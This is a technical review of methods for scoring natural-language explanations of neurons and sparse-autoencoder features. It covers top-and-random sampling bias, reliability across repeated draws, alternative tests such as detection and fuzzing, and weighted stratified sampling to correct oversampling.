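The paper's introductory example has a neuron that activates only on pets and six images, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" fits all six images, including three on which the neuron does not activate, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. The explanation "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.67. A good measure should score both below "pet", so it cannot use recall or precision alone, because "animal" has the same recall as "pet" and "dog" has the same precision.

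Two tests apply this idea to large datasets. The missing-labels test deletes each label of the correct concept with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test keeps the correct labels and adds new ones to random inputs until the concept is about twice as common, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

The team rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1 and counts a fall in score only if it exceeds 0.001. Correlation normally runs from −1 to 1, so rescaling halves any fall in it. A measure passes if its score falls in more than 90 per cent of cases in both tests.

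For a rare concept, deleting half the labels reduces recall to 0.5 and leaves precision at 1, while doubling the labels reduces precision to 0.5 and leaves recall at 1. Both changes therefore lower the correlation over a whole dataset by the same amount, from 1 to about √(1 × 0.5), or 0.71.

For the top-and-random version, the team drew 25 inputs from the 0.2 per cent with the highest activations and 25 at random from the whole dataset.

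### Ideal neurons at five firing rates

Oikarinen and colleagues began with simulated neurons that are active exactly when the concept is present, so the correct explanation always scores 1. They ran each test 1,000 times at each of five firing rates, with 500,000 inputs per run. These are the results with extra labels, with the average falls on the rescaled range:

| Firing rate | Whole dataset: runs with a fall | Average fall | Top-and-random: runs with a fall | Average fall |
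|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 0.478 | 100% | 0.493 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.167 | 92.8% | 0.029 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.148 | 22.6% | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.147 | 2.7% | 0.0002 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.146 | 0.1% | 0.0000 |

The top-and-random score fell in 43.64 per cent of runs on average. That average depends on the firing rates the team chose, and it would have been lower if they had included more neurons that rarely fire.

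A short calculation reproduces the fourth column. The top inputs already have the correct label, so only the 25 random inputs can gain a new one. Doubling a concept with firing rate p gives each random input a probability p of gaining a label. The probability that at least one of the 25 does is therefore 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, which is 93 per cent at a firing rate of 10 per cent, 22 per cent at 1 per cent and 2.5 per cent at 0.1 per cent. For a rare neuron, most samples contain no false labels, and in those samples the damaged explanation scores the same as the correct one.

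The paper also plots the average fall against the firing rate for other measures. Above a firing rate of about 10 per cent, every measure except recall detects the extra labels. At lower rates, the average fall shrinks towards zero for the measures that fail the test but stays well above zero for whole-dataset correlation and the other measures that pass. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that most failures come from poor handling of rare concepts, and note that this matters particularly for SAEs.

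When labels were missing, however, the top-and-random score fell in every run at all five rates. If all 25 top inputs start with the correct label, the chance that none loses it is about one in 34 million.

### Why extra top inputs make correlation behave like recall

As in the earlier on/off calculations, adding active inputs to the sample raises precision but leaves recall unchanged on average.

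For example, if a neuron has a firing rate of 1 per cent and an explanation has twice as many labels as it should, the explanation's precision is 0.5 over the whole dataset but about 0.99 in an even mix of top and random inputs. Deleting half of the correct labels instead gives a recall of 0.5 in both. Both explanations score about 0.7 over the whole dataset, but in the even mix the one that is too broad scores 0.99 and the one that is too narrow scores about 0.58.

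The 0.99 assumes an even mix large enough for chance not to matter. For a neuron that fires on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the broad explanation would score 0.999 in such a mix. Sample size could in principle explain part of the difference in the paper, though, because it compares 50 inputs with an entire dataset. As with the explanation "the word stop", a larger sample with the same proportions would make the fall easier to measure but no bigger.

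### Results for real units

The team then ran both tests in eight settings. Six use vision models, with either ImageNet (photographs of objects), Places365 (scenes) or CUB200 (birds with labelled attributes). The other two use GPT-2 models on 204,800 tokens of web text. The units tested in the GPT-2 models are the outputs for the 500 most common tokens. Each output predicts whether its token will come next, so the labels come from the text.

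The table gives the share of units whose top-and-random score fell:

| Units | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, output units of a vision transformer | 98% | 45% |
| ImageNet, hidden neurons of ResNet-50 | 85% | 51% |
| Places365, output units of ResNet-18 | 95% | 49% |
| Places365, hidden neurons of ResNet-18 | 83% | 51% |
| CUB200, units trained to detect bird attributes | 99% | 93% |
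| CUB200, linear probes for the same attributes | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-2 small, output units | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-2 XL, output units | 75% | 51% |

With extra labels, whole-dataset correlation fell for an average of 99.92 per cent of units, while the top-and-random version fell for 60.26 per cent. With missing labels, the averages were 99.41 and 87.83 per cent respectively. Whole-dataset correlation fell for at least 97 per cent of units in every setting.

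The 60.26 per cent average covers eight settings with very different results. Both bird settings are above 90 per cent because their attributes are common, since the team kept only those present in at least 5 per cent of images. The other six settings average 49 per cent, about what a coin toss would give.

This is far more than the ideal neurons would suggest. An ImageNet class covers 0.1 per cent of the images, so a random extra label should rarely appear among the 50 sampled inputs. Yet the score fell for 47 per cent of the output units that represent single classes. The team probably drew a new sample for the damaged explanation, so the score went up or down by chance. This would not matter for an ideal neuron, because the correct explanation scores 1 on any sample. If the team did draw a new sample, the 49 per cent reflects sampling noise and does not mean that the score detected the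 extra labels about half the time. Tripling the labels instead of doubling them raised the share only slightly for the vision transformer, from 45 to 48 per cent.

Random extras are also artificial errors, since a real explanation that is too broad usually covers related things. To check whether this mattered, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the extras with the smallest broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Whole-dataset correlation then fell for 99.58 per cent of single-class units, compared with 100 per cent for random extras. Top-and-random scores fell for 70 per cent, up from 47 per cent. They describe the results as essentially identical, which is true for whole-dataset correlation but not for top-and-random scoring.

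One reason may be that the top 0.2 per cent of images is twice the size of an ImageNet class, so at least half of these images must come from other classes. Those images are probably similar to the correct class, and a broader category would wrongly include many of them. The broader category may also more than double the number of labels. Top-and-random scoring is therefore more likely to detect a broad explanation when the near misses also have high activations, although 70 per cent is still well below what is needed to pass.

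Spearman's rank correlation failed both tests even over the whole dataset. The score fell for only 64 per cent of units with missing labels and 49 per cent with extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the many inputs that neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, which largely determine the ranks.

### Ranking correct explanations above wrong ones

A measure could pass both tests and still be a poor way to choose between explanations, so Oikarinen and colleagues scored every unit in each setting with every explanation available there. The 1,000 ImageNet output units and 1,000 class names alone give a million pairs, of which only 1,000 are correct.

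They ranked the pairs by score and calculated the area under the precision–recall curve. This area is roughly what results from going down the list, noting at each correct pair what share of the pairs so far are correct, and averaging those shares. If there were two correct pairs, in first and fourth place, the shares would be 1 and 0.5, and their average would be 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives almost 0 because correct pairs are so rare.

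Across ten settings, whole-dataset correlation averaged 0.8765, the best of all the measures. Top-and-random correlation averaged 0.6606, slightly worse than recall, which averaged 0.6722 even though it ignores false alarms.

Six of the settings show where the difference arises:

| Units and explanations | Source of labels | Whole dataset | Top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | Dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 |
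| ImageNet classes and broader categories | Dataset | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet classes | SigLIP | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet classes and broader categories | SigLIP | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Common tokens, GPT-2 small | Text | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Common tokens, GPT-2 XL | Text | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same model and images. In the first, each image belongs to exactly one class, so no explanation can be too broad, and even recall ranks the pairs almost perfectly. The second adds 400 units for broader categories, and the names of those categories. A unit for beagles can now be paired with "dog", which covers all the images that activate it and many others. The top-and-random result falls from 1.00 to 0.44, while whole-dataset correlation falls by only 0.06. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that top-and-random scoring favours explanations that are too broad, because it uses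 real alternative explanations instead of random labels.

SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, is the closest thing to a simulator in these tests. With SigLIP's labels, top-and-random scoring did much worse even when there were no broader categories. SigLIP may give similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, high values on the same images. A sample of 25 top images and 25 random ones contains few images that would distinguish the two classes.

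### How far the results apply to simulation scores

Correlation passes the extra-labels test on the whole dataset but fails it on a top-and-random sample, with the same units and labels, so the sampling is at fault, not correlation itself. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers can oversample the top inputs without failing the test if they correct for the oversampling. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a correction of this kind on image neurons with known labels. They recovered the whole-dataset correlation with about 30 times fewer labelled images than uniform sampling needed.

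The size of the failure is harder to generalise to language models because an image has a single activation, whereas a 64-token excerpt has 64, most of them usually zero even in top excerpts. Suppose a feature fires on one token in each of five top excerpts and nowhere in five random ones. That leaves 635 tokens with zero activation, on which an overly broad explanation could wrongly predict activation. If extra labels fall on 0.1 per cent of tokens at random, the sample has a 47 per cent chance of containing at least one, compared with 2.5 per cent for the paper's 25 random inputs. For a feature that fires on 0.01 per cent of tokens, the chance is only 6 per cent. The usual protocol is therefore less prone to this failure than the paper's version, but it still misses most random errors of this kind for very rare features.

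The results from the GPT-2 settings are inconclusive here because those settings sample separate tokens instead of excerpts. None of the eight settings can therefore reproduce the gap Chen found between predicting an excerpt's overall level and predicting its individual tokens.

The team also tried only one mix, of 25 top and 25 random inputs. Choi and colleagues' sample has four top excerpts for every random one, so it should penalise broad explanations even less. The paper also classes Anthropic's 2023 sample as top-and-random, although that sample includes weaker activations and top tokens in new contexts as well.

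It is also uncertain how well the results apply to hidden neurons. Nobody knows the correct explanations of the hidden neurons in the ImageNet and Places365 settings, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the label that best overlapped with the strongest 0.5 per cent of each neuron's activations. The ranking test leaves out hidden neurons, and the team warns that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones.

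The most important difference is that dataset labels contain few errors, while simulators make many. In the tests above, doubling the labels of a rare concept lowers a perfect whole-dataset correlation by 0.29. For a feature that fires on one token in 1,000, the correct explanation scores 0.27 on a very large random sample if the simulator has the earlier hit rate of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 0.01. An explanation that is twice as broad scores 0.26 if the simulator recognises the broader concept equally well.

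The two scores are close because the simulator's own mistakes outnumber those caused by the broad explanation. In 100,000 tokens, the simulator raises 999 false alarms with the correct explanation and only about 89 more with the broad one. If the simulator made errors on 13 per cent of inputs, the rate that the follow-up study measured among paid human raters, the correct explanation would score 0.07 and the broad one less than 0.001 lower. Whole-dataset correlation would then fail the extra-labels test as well. Scores on random text can therefore show that an explanation is too broad only if the simulator rarely raises false alarms when given the correct one.

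## Whether high scores survive fresh text and new draws

Real neurons have no known correct explanation, but researchers can still check whether an explanation that scores well on one set of text also scores well on another. Bills and colleagues warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, because an explanation only describes a correlation.

### Sentences written to test an explanation

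Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn at random from the about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They interpreted each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything that fits the description and on nothing else.

To check the first half of the claim, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. Any activation above zero counted as firing. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. To check the second half, the team searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits the explanation. The same neuron fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.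 The team checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent of them valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

The result is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.55. The 300 explanations averaged 0.64 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.56 for F1. On average, the neuron did not activate on about a third of the phrases that fit its explanation, and about half of the phrases that activated it did not fit.

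As a baseline, Huang and colleagues paired each explanation with a random neuron, which gave an F1 of 0.00. OpenAI's explanations therefore carry information about their neurons, but the baseline is easy to beat because a random neuron seldom fires on any particular concept. When the team trained a linear classifier on the activations of 16 neurons at once, it reached 0.69 with random neurons and 0.73 with neurons that had matching explanations.

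Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This is weak evidence about neurons in general, because all 300 scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

### How much of the gap comes from sampling

Huang and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to the sampling. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". As with "the word stop", five random excerpts will rarely expose the error. In the constructed test, half of the sentences contain "2001", so precision drops to 0.5.

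False alarms missing from the sample cannot account for the whole gap. For a rarely firing on/off neuron, a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 correspond to a correlation of about √(0.64 × 0.50), or 0.57. If the sample contained no false alarms, precision would rise to 1 and the correlation to 0.71, still below 0.8. The explanations must also have had higher recall on OpenAI's excerpts than on the constructed sentences, or the strength of the activations must have raised the score.

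Both are likely. OpenAI's top excerpts contain the strongest activations and resemble the explainer's examples. Correlation also gives strong activations far more influence than weak ones, as shown earlier.

Selection also inflates the high scores. The 1,700 neurons are the top 0.6 per cent of about 300,000, each scored on ten excerpts, so some of them reached 0.8 partly by luck. The average score across all neurons is about 0.15. If 70 per cent of the variance in scores reflected lasting differences between neurons and the rest were noise, a group averaging 0.85 would be expected to average 0.15 + 0.7 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.64, even on new excerpts of the same kind.

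The rest of the gap comes from differences between the tests. Huang and colleagues count a barely positive activation as a full one, which lowers recall. They also give rare and common examples of a concept equal weight. If "2000" were nine times as common as "2001", the broad explanation would be right 90 per cent of the time in ordinary text but only half the time in their test. Vague wording also contributes to the gap. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". A simulator can give a borderline word a low number, but GPT-3.5 had to classify it as fitting or not fitting.

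An F1 of 0.56 is therefore good evidence that a score of 0.8 does not mean a neuron fires on what its explanation describes and on nothing else. It does not tell us what the same explanations would score on random text. Rerunning GPT-4's simulation for the same 300 neurons on a large random sample could provide that estimate.

### The same features on new web text

Chen came closer to such a comparison by having Jev simulate the same features from the same explanations on two sets of text. The old text was Neuronpedia's stored snippets, 17 tokens cut around the feature's strongest activation, plus some in which the feature doesn't activate. The new text was the earlier mix of random and activating 64-token excerpts, in which any activation can be at any position.

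The average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the new excerpts, and 44 of 49 features scored lower. A token's position in a snippet partly reveals whether the feature is active there. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity only on the middle token scored about 0.72 on the snippets and 0.003 on the new excerpts. Chen cautions that the two sets also differ in length and in their share of text that doesn't activate the feature, so the fall does not measure the effect of position alone.

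The ranking of the features was more stable than the level of their scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, compared with a maximum of roughly 0.9 given the noise in each set. Choosing between explanations of the same feature was much harder. Chen scored all 105 explanations that Neuronpedia held for these features, and the highest-scoring explanation of a feature differed between the two sets of text about as often as it did between two halves of the same set. Ten excerpts were enough to separate well-explained features from badly explained ones, but too few to pick the best explanation of a given feature.

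Training a simulator on one kind of text makes its score drop more on new text. Chen trained a small model on the snippets, and its score fell by 63 per cent on the new excerpts, from 0.526 to 0.193. A version trained without any explanations scored 0.438 on the snippets, so much of what the model had learned was where activations usually occur.

High scores from methods other than simulation can also fail to hold up on new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found eight features with automated interpretability scores above 0.9 that did not fire on any of the new passages written to activate them. For three of the eight, the passages may have caused the failure, because they open with the words meant to activate the feature.

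### Agreement with detection and fuzzing

Another check is whether explanations that score well on simulation also score well on tests that need less compute. In detection, a language model picks out the excerpts that activate the feature, and in fuzzing it judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation. Both tests use balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples, so guessing gives 0.5 regardless of how many examples are positive or negative.

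EleutherAI averaged the two accuracies for each explanation and found a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score. The methods therefore share about 37 per cent of their variance (0.61²), so they measure something related, but neither can replace the other on a single feature. Paulo and colleagues later compared the methods on 800 explanations. Fuzzing agreed most closely with simulation, because both depend on finding the right tokens, and detection agreed clearly less.

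This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all the tests can miss that an explanation is too broad. For detection, EleutherAI randomly chose the 20 excerpts on which the feature was inactive, and notes that random counterexamples reveal little about precision. In fuzzing, the model almost always failed to recognise wrongly marked examples. All three methods could therefore agree that "the word stop" is a good explanation.

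Fuzzing also has a shortcut that doesn't require the explanation. Chen reconstructed the markings in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs for 500 features. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. There was no sign that the models relied on this shortcut in the few examples where the rule was wrong.

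Human ratings are a more independent comparison. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fit about 700 texts, on a scale from "not related" to describing the activation of the tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. People rating the fit to a given text can still miss that an explanation is too broad, because the problem is that the explanation would also fit other texts.

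### Replacing the activations

For OpenAI's ablation check, in which simulated activations replace the real ones, Atkinson and Feucht give a formula. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{simulated},\ \text{true})}{D(\text{average},\ \text{true})}$$

D is the average distance between the model's output probabilities in a normal run and in a run with simulated or average activations. If D is 0.02 with simulated activations and 0.05 with the constant average, the score is 0.6. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one that is no better than the average.

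Unlike a correlation, the ablation score depends on the size of the predictions, so a researcher must first convert them from the 0-to-10 scale to the neuron's own units. The score also depends on the text. If a rare feature is inactive throughout an excerpt, its average activation is so close to its true activations that the score's denominator is tiny, and a single false positive can make the score negative. OpenAI's finding that correlation is a reasonable substitute for ablation therefore doesn't show which text to use for either.

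Huang and colleagues ran a different causal test and found that explanation scores were a poor guide to which neurons mattered for a task. They took groups of neurons whose explanations mention the same concept, such as locations. While GPT-2 XL processed a sentence like "The capital of Canada is", they set these neurons to the values they take for another country and checked whether the model now named that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons with high-scoring explanations for the concept had no more effect than random neurons. Neurons chosen because they fired on the concept's words, and little elsewhere, had far more effect.

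### Repeating the evaluation

A score can also change when the feature and the type of text stay the same. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this in July 2026 for SAE features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the evaluation at a time: the collection the text came from (four options), the random draw of texts (five), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases). Gemini Flash did all the scoring. Each experiment covered 159 to 267 features.

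Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-feature variance measures how far features differ from each other, and the within-feature variance measures how far one feature's score moves when the evaluation is repeated. Three invented features show how the ICC works:

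| Feature | First draw | Second draw, same order | Second draw, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the second draw keeps the order, the ICC is 0.95. If it changes the order as in the last column, the ICC is −0.36, although the average is the same. The estimate can be negative, even though a true share of variance cannot, when scores for the same feature differ more than expected from the spread of the features' averages.

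These are the ICCs for simulation scores:

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Draw of texts | −0.021 | −0.049 |
| Text collection | 0.028 | 0.155 |
| Explainer | 0.568 | 0.435 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.860 | 0.930 |

Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as good. By this standard, a feature's score in one draw does not predict its score in the next. On Pythia, the lists of the ten highest-scoring features from two draws shared fewer than one feature on average, as expected by chance. The lists from two wordings of the same explanations shared about seven.

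A feature for program code may be easy to predict in code and hard to predict in Wikipedia, so low agreement between collections is not necessarily an error. Van der Ben and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the low agreement, because scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text.

Agreement between wordings may be high because the simulator's predictions depend on the meaning the paraphrases share, or because they depend mainly on the texts, which stayed the same, and little on the explanation. Swapping explanations between features, as Chen did, would distinguish these two causes. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases that it then scored. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC on Pythia was slightly lower, at 0.797.

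In their main text, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59 per cent of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores to the draw, but their detailed results give 50 per cent (interval 46 to 54). The figure for Apertus is 47 per cent. The text collection accounts for 38 per cent of the variance in Pythia and 39 per cent in Apertus, and the design of the SAE for only 2 and 3 per cent. Together with the shares for explainer and wording, these add up to about 100 per cent, which leaves no room for lasting differences between features. The 50 per cent is therefore best read as a share of the variation that the experiments introduced, and it would change with a different choice of collections or explainers.

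### Why the draws differed so much

For each draw, van der Ben and colleagues picked ten texts at random from the 100 that activate the feature most, and had Gemini write a new explanation from them. The explanation and the text therefore changed together, but the explanations were usually similar. For one Pythia feature, all five explanations described algebraic equations in nearly the same words, yet the scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the scoring text.

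They also describe average scores as stable across most conditions. This holds for the four text collections, where the Pythia averages lie between 0.567 and 0.705, but not for the draws:

| Draw | Average, Pythia-160M | Average, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| Second | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| Third | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| Fourth | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| Fifth | −0.124 | −0.128 |

Averages over 239 Pythia features differ by up to 0.65, and they rank in the same order for two unrelated models. If each feature's texts were an independent random draw, the averages should differ by no more than about 0.05, so something must have shifted the scores of most features together.

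A shared random seed could have caused this by picking the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 texts and presenting them in the same order. If Gemini also tends to give higher numbers to texts near the start of a list, for example, its predictions would match the real order of activations in some draws and reverse it in others, regardless of the explanation.

The shift accounts for much of the instability in the algebra example. Subtracting each draw's average leaves four of the feature's five scores within 0.09 of zero, with only the second further away. The shift also lowers the ICC, which counts a change shared by all features as variation within each feature. On Pythia, the ICC could not have exceeded about 0.5 even if every draw had ranked the features identically. But the published averages and spreads imply that removing the shift would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 on Pythia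 and 0.04 on Apertus, so the rankings were close to random.

### Whether the study measured token-level simulation

The near-random rankings may reflect how few numbers went into each score. Van der Ben and colleagues describe token-level predictions, but they seem to have prompted the model for one number per text. The number of language model calls is consistent with this. The draw experiment on Apertus used 3,975 calls, or five for each of five draws on 159 features. That is enough for one explanation and one call for each of the study's four scoring methods. A single call would have had to return 320 numbers to cover every token of ten 32-token texts.

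The spread of the scores supports the same conclusion. Correlations between unrelated lists of numbers have a standard deviation of 0.33 when each list has ten numbers and 0.23 when each has twenty. Within each draw, the standard deviation of the Pythia scores was between 0.21 and 0.35, about what noise alone would produce if each score compared one number per text across ten or twenty texts. With 320 independent tokens, noise alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.06, although real tokens are not independent and would give more.

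If the simulator predicted one number per text, the study measured how well it could rank strongly activating texts, which is a much harder and noisier task than telling active tokens from silent ones. The negative average in the fifth draw also suggests that few of the scored texts were silent, since silent texts would have been easy to rank last. The near-zero ICCs would then apply to this version of simulation and would not contradict Chen's token-by-token scores, which stayed in mostly the same order when the text changed.

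The study tested one scoring model and one layer in each subject model, and van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that the results generalise to others.

### What averages and rankings can support

Averaging over a few hundred features removes most of the noise in individual scores but keeps any error the features share. Researchers can therefore compare two SAEs on their averages if they select and order the text the same way for both and the difference is large compared with the variation between draws. Comparing averages from two papers that selected text differently is much riskier. On Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues' averages were around 0.7 with each feature's ten strongest texts and 0.19 across the five draws from the top 100. The largest difference between SAE designs was 0.15, and the design with the lowest average on Pythia had the highest on Apertus.

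Runs with the same settings did not always produce similar averages. Four of the experiments include a run with the same type of SAE, text collection, explainer and scorer, but each used its own selection of features. The averages from these runs range from 0.67 to 0.74 on Pythia and from 0.49 to 0.67 on Apertus. A difference of 0.1 between two Apertus averages would therefore be weak evidence that a change in settings affected the scores, even with 250 features in each average.

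Ranking single features reliably can take many draws. A researcher who picks the ten best-explained features for closer study, or reports the share of neurons above 0.8, relies on individual scores and will select partly for luck. Averaging several draws reduces the effect of luck, but slowly when each draw is unreliable. With an ICC of 0.12 for one draw, it would take just over 20 draws to reach 0.75, and with an ICC of 0.04, about 70. Chen's features needed far fewer texts, so the number of draws has to be based on a reliability test of the procedure in use. Van der Ben and colleagues include such a test in their reporting checklist.

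## Correcting the sample with strata and weights

Repeating a draw shows how much a score varies, but the average of twenty top-and-random scores is still a score for a mix of text that the subject model rarely processes. To estimate the score for ordinary text, a researcher can keep oversampling active text and then weight the results to undo the oversampling. Running the subject model takes little compute, so the researcher can run it on millions of tokens to measure how common each kind of text is, and run the simulator only on a small sample.

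### A weighted correlation

An item's weight is its frequency in ordinary text divided by its frequency in the sample. If wᵢ is the weight of token i, and p̄_w and ā_w are the weighted averages of the predictions and activations, the weighted correlation is

$$r_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i(p_i-\bar p_w)(a_i-\bar a_w)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(p_i-\bar p_w)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(a_i-\bar a_w)^2}}$$

With equal weights, this is the usual Pearson correlation.

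In the earlier on/off calculations, a simulator with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 scored 0.89 when the feature fired on 10 per cent of the sample. Suppose the feature fires on only 0.1 per cent of ordinary text. Active tokens are then 100 times too common in the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. Silent tokens are slightly too rare and get a weight of 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11. For a sample of 10,000 tokens, the counts are:

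| Outcome | Tokens in the sample | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 900 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Miss | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| False alarm | 90 | 1.11 | 99.9 |
| Correct silence | 8,910 | 1.11 | 9,890.1 |

The last column matches what 10,000 tokens of ordinary text would contain on average. Only 8 per cent of the predicted activity in that column is correct, and the score falls from 0.89 to 0.27.

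A random sample of 10,000 tokens would also give a score of about 0.27, but it would contain only about ten active tokens instead of 1,000. If tokens are independent, the random sample's score has a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.013 for the weighted score. A researcher would need about fourteen times as much random text to match the weighted score's precision.

### Why the weights belong to excerpts

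The calculation assumes that the silent tokens in the sample resemble silent tokens in general, which is usually untrue if they come from top excerpts. In the earlier "lawyer" example, the false-alarm rate was 20 per cent in top excerpts and 0.1 per cent in random ones, and the score on random excerpts alone was 0.65.

Suppose a researcher pools equal numbers of top and random excerpts and weights the tokens only by whether the feature fires. The silent tokens then have an average false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent, and the weighted score is 0.09. The weighted sample has the right firing rate but contains far too much legal text.

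Weighting whole excerpts avoids this. The researcher divides ordinary text into groups called strata and gives every token in an excerpt the weight of that excerpt's stratum. If the top stratum holds 20 of 50,000 excerpts, it makes up 0.04 per cent of the text but half of the sample, so its weight is 0.0004 / 0.5 = 0.0008. The other excerpts have a weight of almost 2. The weighted score is 0.66, slightly above the random-only score because the top excerpts are also part of ordinary text.

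Active tokens have the same problem, because those in top excerpts tend to have strong activations. Token weights would apply the hit rate for strong activations to weak ones, whereas with excerpt weights the weak activations come from the random excerpts.

Weights cannot make up for text that had no chance of entering the sample. A top-only sample leaves out the other 99.96 per cent of excerpts. Cunningham and colleagues' random sample leaves out every excerpt in which the SAE feature never activates. The simulator may wrongly predict activation in those excerpts, and the sample provides no evidence of how often this happens.

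### The cost of large weights

With correct excerpt weights, the usual sample of five top and five random excerpts gives almost the same result as the five random excerpts alone, because the top five have a combined weight of 0.004 out of 10. Weighting therefore removes the bias but leaves a sample that is far too small.

A better design oversamples from all the excerpts in which the feature fires, including those where it fires weakly. Suppose the feature fires on 0.1 per cent of tokens, always in groups of five, so that 1.28 per cent of excerpts contain a firing. A random sample of 100 excerpts would include one or two of them. A researcher who instead takes 50 active and 50 silent excerpts can measure the hit rate on 250 active tokens.

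The false-alarm rate is now the main source of uncertainty in the score. Each token in a silent excerpt has 77 times the weight of a token in an active one, so one false alarm there counts as much as 77 hits. If the simulator raises a false alarm on one silent token in 1,000, the 50 silent excerpts will contain about three on average. In roughly nine samples out of ten, the number will be between one and six, and the score will range from 0.81 with one false alarm to 0.54 with six.

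Adding more active excerpts would hardly help. The researcher needs more silent excerpts, preferably ones in which the simulator is likely to make mistakes.

### Choosing inputs with a cheap model

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses human raters to evaluate explanations of vision neurons. Each rater sees an explanation and fifteen images, and selects the images that contain the concept. Labelling all 50,000 images in the dataset for one explanation would cost about $600, so the paper estimates the correlation from a sample, using a cheap model to choose informative images.

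The ideal probability of sampling an image is proportional to |ā × c̄|, where ā is the neuron's activation on the image and c̄ is the concept label, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Images that contribute most to the correlation are then sampled most often. Since the labels are unknown before the study, the image–text model SigLIP estimates them.

The team mixes this rule with uniform sampling, which gets a 20 per cent share, and weights each image by its uniform probability divided by its probability under the mixture. The uniform share gives every image at least a fifth of its uniform probability, so no weight can exceed 5. In an earlier version of the work, Oikarinen and colleagues only added a small constant to the product, which allows much larger weights.

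The 2026 version reports that about 13 times fewer labelled images are needed, compared with 30 times fewer in the earlier version. It also estimates a higher rater error rate, 23 per cent instead of 13. Combining several raters' answers with Bayes' rule reduces the labelling needed by another factor of about three, for a total reduction of about 40 times.

The saving depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images per neuron, guided sampling cut the average relative error from 68 to 9 per cent for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts on which SigLIP was close to chance, the error fell only from 27.1 to 26.8 per cent. If no lightweight model is available, images can be sampled by squared activation, which Oikarinen and colleagues found less accurate than SigLIP's guidance but much better than uniform sampling.

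The team then compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, with 180 images and three raters per explanation. The whole study cost $2,160. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations, which the team thinks is probably why it did best.

### What would change for text

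A language-model simulator usually processes a whole excerpt at once, so a researcher would sample and weight excerpts instead of single inputs. The guide could be a small simulator like Choi and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, and a model that takes more compute could make the final predictions on the chosen excerpts.

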